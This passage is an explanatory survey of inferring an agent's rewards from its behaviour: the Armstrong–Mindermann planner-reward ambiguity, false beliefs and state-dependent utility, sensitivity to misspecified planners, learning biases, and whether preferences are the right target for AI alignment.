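These results are proven only for programming languages in which the conversions are short, which Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable. One could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the agent's true planner and reward function, which would make the true explanation the simplest. There is no accepted definition of a reasonable language, but the assumption that the conversions are short is fairly mild, because in ordinary languages "pick the largest" and "pick the smallest" take about the same amount of code.

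A bigger weakness is that two explanations can be "about equally simple" and still differ greatly in probability. Under a simplicity prior, an explanation that is ten bits shorter is about 1,000 times as probable. The theorem limits the difference in complexity between R and −R but doesn't show which is simpler, so the prior could favour the wrong one as easily as the right one.

The last part of the argument is a conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to determine the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people differed over which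 choices in a well-known lottery problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a reasonable pair must contain a great deal of information that the policy doesn't.

### Is the true explanation really more complex?

This evidence shows that a reasonable pair is complex, but it does not establish the conjecture, because human behaviour is also complex. If people pursue goals with a biased planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might compute those goals and run that planner. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since each would need the same program plus a conversion. The theorems do not rule this out.

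Critics also object that the argument would undermine physics. The history of the universe can also be split into laws and initial conditions in degenerate ways, such as an empty initial state and a "law" that lists every event. Yet a preference for simple laws has served physicists well. One reply is that physicists can test their laws with new experiments, whereas an observer who knows the agent's whole policy can already predict the result of every experiment on it. Splitting the policy into a planner and a reward function adds nothing to those predictions and matters only for deciding what the agent wants.

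A better reply is that the observer can use a reasonable pair to compute the agent's biases, meaning how far it falls short of its own goals in each situation. For the indifferent and greedy pairs, the shortfall is always zero. A program that supplies both the behaviour and a complicated list of shortfalls must be longer than one that supplies only the behaviour, unless there is a simple way to derive the list from the behaviour. Nobody has found one, which is some evidence for the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

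Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains a problem. If the simplest explanation turned out to be a biased planner with sensible goals, an observer would still have at most a few bits of evidence against the opposite goals.

### Assumptions that would help

The argument from simplicity also fails under other measures of complexity. Limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward function's allows the indifferent pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex excludes both pairs, but allows mixtures that use one pair in some states and the other in the rest. Counting running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, because that planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

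Assumptions about what the planner does are far more effective. Chambers and colleagues assume that an agent choosing between two options usually picks the better one. This assumption rules out both the indifferent and the reversed agent, but it is false for an agent with a strong systematic bias.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming resource rationality, meaning that the agent makes good use of limited time and computing power. Habits, for example, save the time and computation that planning takes. This assumption gives the observer a principled list of likely mistakes, and Tan and colleagues argue that it may avoid the problem that makes a simplicity prior fail. It excludes an agent that works against its own rewards, but an agent that is rewarded for doing exactly what it does is perfectly resource-rational, so the observer also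 has to restrict the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that many biases may have been efficient only in our ancestors' environment, and that explaining biases as efficient assumes people's goals are roughly evolution's goals.

Looking inside the agent can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob is betting as if he has them. Alice calls, either because she wants his money and thinks the odds favour her, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and thinks his confidence is justified. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is low, she wants him to win. However, the observer has to know which part of the procedure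 represents the chance of winning, which can be difficult because a programmer's label may be wrong and a brain has no labels.

An agent's own statements are evidence about its utility function only if the observer assumes that the agent is usually sincere and has some insight into its own motives. Someone who says "I should be exercising instead of watching television" appears to be identifying a mistake, but speaking is also behaviour, and the indifferent planner produces that sentence as easily as any other action. People's assessments of their own values also change with the order of the questions.

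Armstrong and Mindermann call all of these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and no observation can establish them. Their theorem doesn't show that the assumptions have to be strong. People often agree when they judge each other's motives and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that make this possible.

### False beliefs and odd preferences

An agent that plans perfectly can still mislead an observer if it has false beliefs. For the bird in the first section, flying has a reward of −2, each step in the field has a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9, so it should fly to the field. If it wrongly believes that a storm will blow it back on 90% of attempts, it will value an attempt at −2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = −1.1 and stay in its nest. An observer who knows what the field is worth to the bird, and assumes that the bird knows the weather, will conclude that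 flying has a reward of −9 or lower.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes this a general objection to revealed preference. A choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences, so it reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, when she is only asleep. If an observer describes his options as death and life with Juliet, Romeo seems to prefer death. An economist can instead describe the options as Romeo saw them, death and life without Juliet, but this requires knowing his beliefs first. Hausman concludes that preferences are states of mind that explain choices only together with beliefs.

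Sometimes even a complete record of choices among bets can't separate an agent's beliefs from its utilities. Suppose a homeowner is indifferent between receiving a small sum if there is a flood and receiving the same sum if there isn't. The homeowner may think a flood has a probability of 1/2 and value money equally either way. Or the homeowner may put the probability at 1/4 but value money three times as much after a flood, when there are repairs to pay for. Both explain the indifference, the second because 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1.

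This is the problem of state-dependent utility. The agent maximises the sum of pₛuₛ(xₛ), where pₛ is the probability of state s and uₛ(xₛ) is the utility of payment xₛ in that state. Multiplying any pₛ by a positive number and dividing uₛ by the same number leaves every choice unchanged, and the observer can then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the standard account of how choices reveal probabilities, therefore gets unique probabilities only by assuming that each prize is equally valuable in every state. *Recovering Utility* makes the same assumption when it infers beliefs about rain from bets.

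Sequential problems have a similar trade-off. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the economists' aim as inferring the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs together. But the formula that recovers a logit agent's rewards from its action probabilities can fit those probabilities whatever beliefs about the next state are assumed, so the observer can detect a false belief only by restricting the rewards. Economists often assume instead that people's beliefs are correct (rational expectations), or ask people what they expect.

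*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its world model, which includes its rewards and its beliefs about causes. It considers every world model consistent with the agent's past behaviour, rather than selecting one, and works out which actions the agent might take in a new setting.

The agent may also have beliefs about the observer. Suppose a good is worth 10 to a shopper and costs 6 today. The shopper expects the seller to charge 9 tomorrow after a sale and 3 after a refusal. Buying on both days gains 4 + 1 = 5, but refusing today and buying tomorrow gains 7. A shopper who refuses at 6 and buys at 3 looks like someone who values the good at 5. These choices would pass any consistency test, so the observer can avoid the mistake only by considering what the shopper could gain by misleading the seller.

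### Assuming a slightly wrong planner

The observer has to assume something about how the agent decides, and so needs to know how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does. A good fit to the observed choices doesn't show that the assumption is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the maximum-entropy model for some reward function. If the agent doesn't decide the way that model assumes, this reward function may not be the agent's.

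Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors about how the agent decides are harmless, assuming unlimited data. If the observer correctly assumes the logit choice rule but has the wrong scaling factor, all the inferred losses are wrong by the same factor, so the ranking of policies is still correct. Even if the agent doesn't follow the logit rule, the reward function fitted under that rule has the correct optimal policies in that environment, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

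An observer who assumes the agent is perfectly optimal can mistake its errors for preferences. If the agent eats the muffin 90% of the time and the cake 10%, this observer must treat both choices as optimal and conclude that the agent likes them equally, even if it chose the cake by mistake.

Skalse and Abate also found in 2023 that a wrong discount factor can give the wrong optimal policies, but they expected a nearly correct factor to give nearly correct results. Testing this requires a measure of how wrong a reward function is. Ordinary distance won't do, because R and 100R are far apart but imply the same behaviour, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close together but imply opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure called the STARC distance. It works as follows:

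1. For each reward function, consider all the versions that differ from it by potential shaping, or by how they divide an action's average reward among its possible next states. Take the smallest version, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared rewards.
2. Divide it by its length, so that the scale of the rewards doesn't matter.
3. Halve the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that optimising one function loses little under the other. Any reward function that distinguishes between policies is 0.5 away from a constant one. Skalse and Abate also give 0.5 as the distance between unrelated functions, whose standardised versions are at right angles, but their formula gives about 0.71.

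The table summarises their results for an observer who uses the logit choice rule and places no limits on the rewards.

| What the observer gets wrong | Error in the reward function |
|---|---|
| The scaling factor | None |
| The discount factor, by any amount | No guarantee below 0.5 |
| The transition probabilities, by any amount | No guarantee below 0.5 |
| The agent's action probabilities, by any amount | No guarantee below 1 |

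The result for discount factors comes from potential shaping. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or through B. Its discount factor is 0.9, but the observer thinks it is 0.89. The observer can take any reward function that fits, add 890 to the reward for going from A to B, and subtract 1,000 from the reward for going from B to C. At 0.89 the changes cancel, since 890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, so the new function fits equally well. But at 0.9 they make the route through B worth 10 less. If the original rewards were around 1, this is enough to change which route is best for the agent. With larger changes to the rewards, a smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

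The example depends on enormous rewards. If every reward had to lie between −1 and 1, the reward for going from B to C could change by at most 2, which would change the comparison between the routes by at most 0.02. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and that restricting the reward functions might remove some of the negative results. But the restriction must not exclude the true function, and limits on individual rewards may be less effective when effects can build up over many steps.

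The result for action probabilities is less alarming than it looks, because it relies on agents that are nearly indifferent between their actions. If an agent picks A over B 50.1% of the time, an error of 0.2 percentage points reverses the inferred preference. The same error wouldn't reverse it for an agent that picks its favourite action 90% of the time in every state.

Methods with simplified planners can also work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project in which researchers used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. But a model can recommend good routes without correctly explaining why travellers choose them.

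### Learning the biases along with the rewards

An observer can allow for particular biases and infer them together with the rewards, instead of assuming that the agent is nearly optimal. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2015 for agents with false beliefs and agents that give in to temptation. Suppose an agent values a salad at 10 and a doughnut at 6, and divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. At home, with the doughnut 3 steps away and the salad 5 steps away, it prefers the salad (10/6 ≈ 1.67) to the doughnut (6/4 = 1.5). At the doughnut shop, with the salad 2 steps away, it prefers the doughnut (6) to the salad (10/3 ≈ 3.33).

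An observer who didn't allow for this bias might conclude that the agent had wanted a doughnut all along. An observer who allows for it can consider both explanations and use other behaviour to help choose between them. If the agent sometimes avoids the doughnut shop by taking a longer route to the salad, it probably prefers the salad and expects to be tempted. This works because the observer considers only a few kinds of planner, so a bias that none of them has can still distort the inferred rewards.

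Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested many models of bias from psychology in *Human irrationality*. According to Skalse, they confirmed that the wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards and that a more accurate model reduces them. They also found that biases can be informative. In one example, two prizes lie near a hole. A rational agent stays away whichever prize is larger, so its behaviour reveals nothing about them. An over-optimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the larger prize. An observer therefore learns more from the over-optimistic agent, but only if the observer knows that the agent is over-optimistic.

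Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to avoid lists of biases. They replaced the planner with a differentiable one, a model whose settings the observer can adjust gradually to fit the agent's behaviour. To limit the ambiguity, they used two kinds of assumption. One was that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks and can learn the planner from those. The other was that the agent is close to noisily rational, so the learned planner starts as noisily rational and then adapts.

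Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could recover the rewards better than assuming the wrong bias, but this benefit was much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a learned approximation. They recommend a middle ground between flexible learning and known biases. Their results reflect the planners available in 2019. A more accurate learned planner would reduce the loss but would still require an assumption like the two they used.

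Most of this work also assumes that the agent's policy stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies an agent that is still learning how to get what it wants. For example, a newcomer to a city may try a bad restaurant once and never return. An observer who treats all of the newcomer's meals as equally informed choices will overestimate how much the newcomer likes that restaurant.

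### Are preferences the right target?

Tan and colleagues argue that a reward function would be the wrong target for AI systems that act on people's behalf, even if an observer could recover it perfectly. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice. Someone's preference for one film over another doesn't show whether they value its humour or its beauty, so it is a poor guide to what they would think of a new film.

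They also argue that some values have no common scale. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom may find neither option better, but not find them equally good either. Adding a little money to the democracy may not make it the better option. The person might choose the secure country over the democracy with the extra money, and later choose the democracy without the extra money over the secure country. Since more money is better, these choices form a cycle that no utility function fits, although the person needn't have made a mistake at either step.

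Tan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then decides. For AI systems, they suggest replacing preferences as the target with standards suited to the system's role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards.

A defender of utility functions can answer that people have to choose even when their values don't share a scale. If their choices are consistent, a utility function represents those choices, whatever the reasons behind them. Inconsistent choices can leave a person worse off. Someone who swaps democracy and the extra money for security, and then swaps security for democracy alone, has given up the money for nothing. Tan and colleagues reply that agents can avoid such losses without a complete ranking.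 One way is never to accept an option worse than one they have already given up.

The strongest reason to keep preferences may be that the alternative leaves the observer with the same problem. The observer still has to infer from what people say and do which standards they accept and how they weigh their values, and this takes the same kinds of assumption about beliefs, sincerity and mistakes. Tan and colleagues also accept that reward functions can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other. Buying groceries is probably such a task, but choosing a country to live in may not be.
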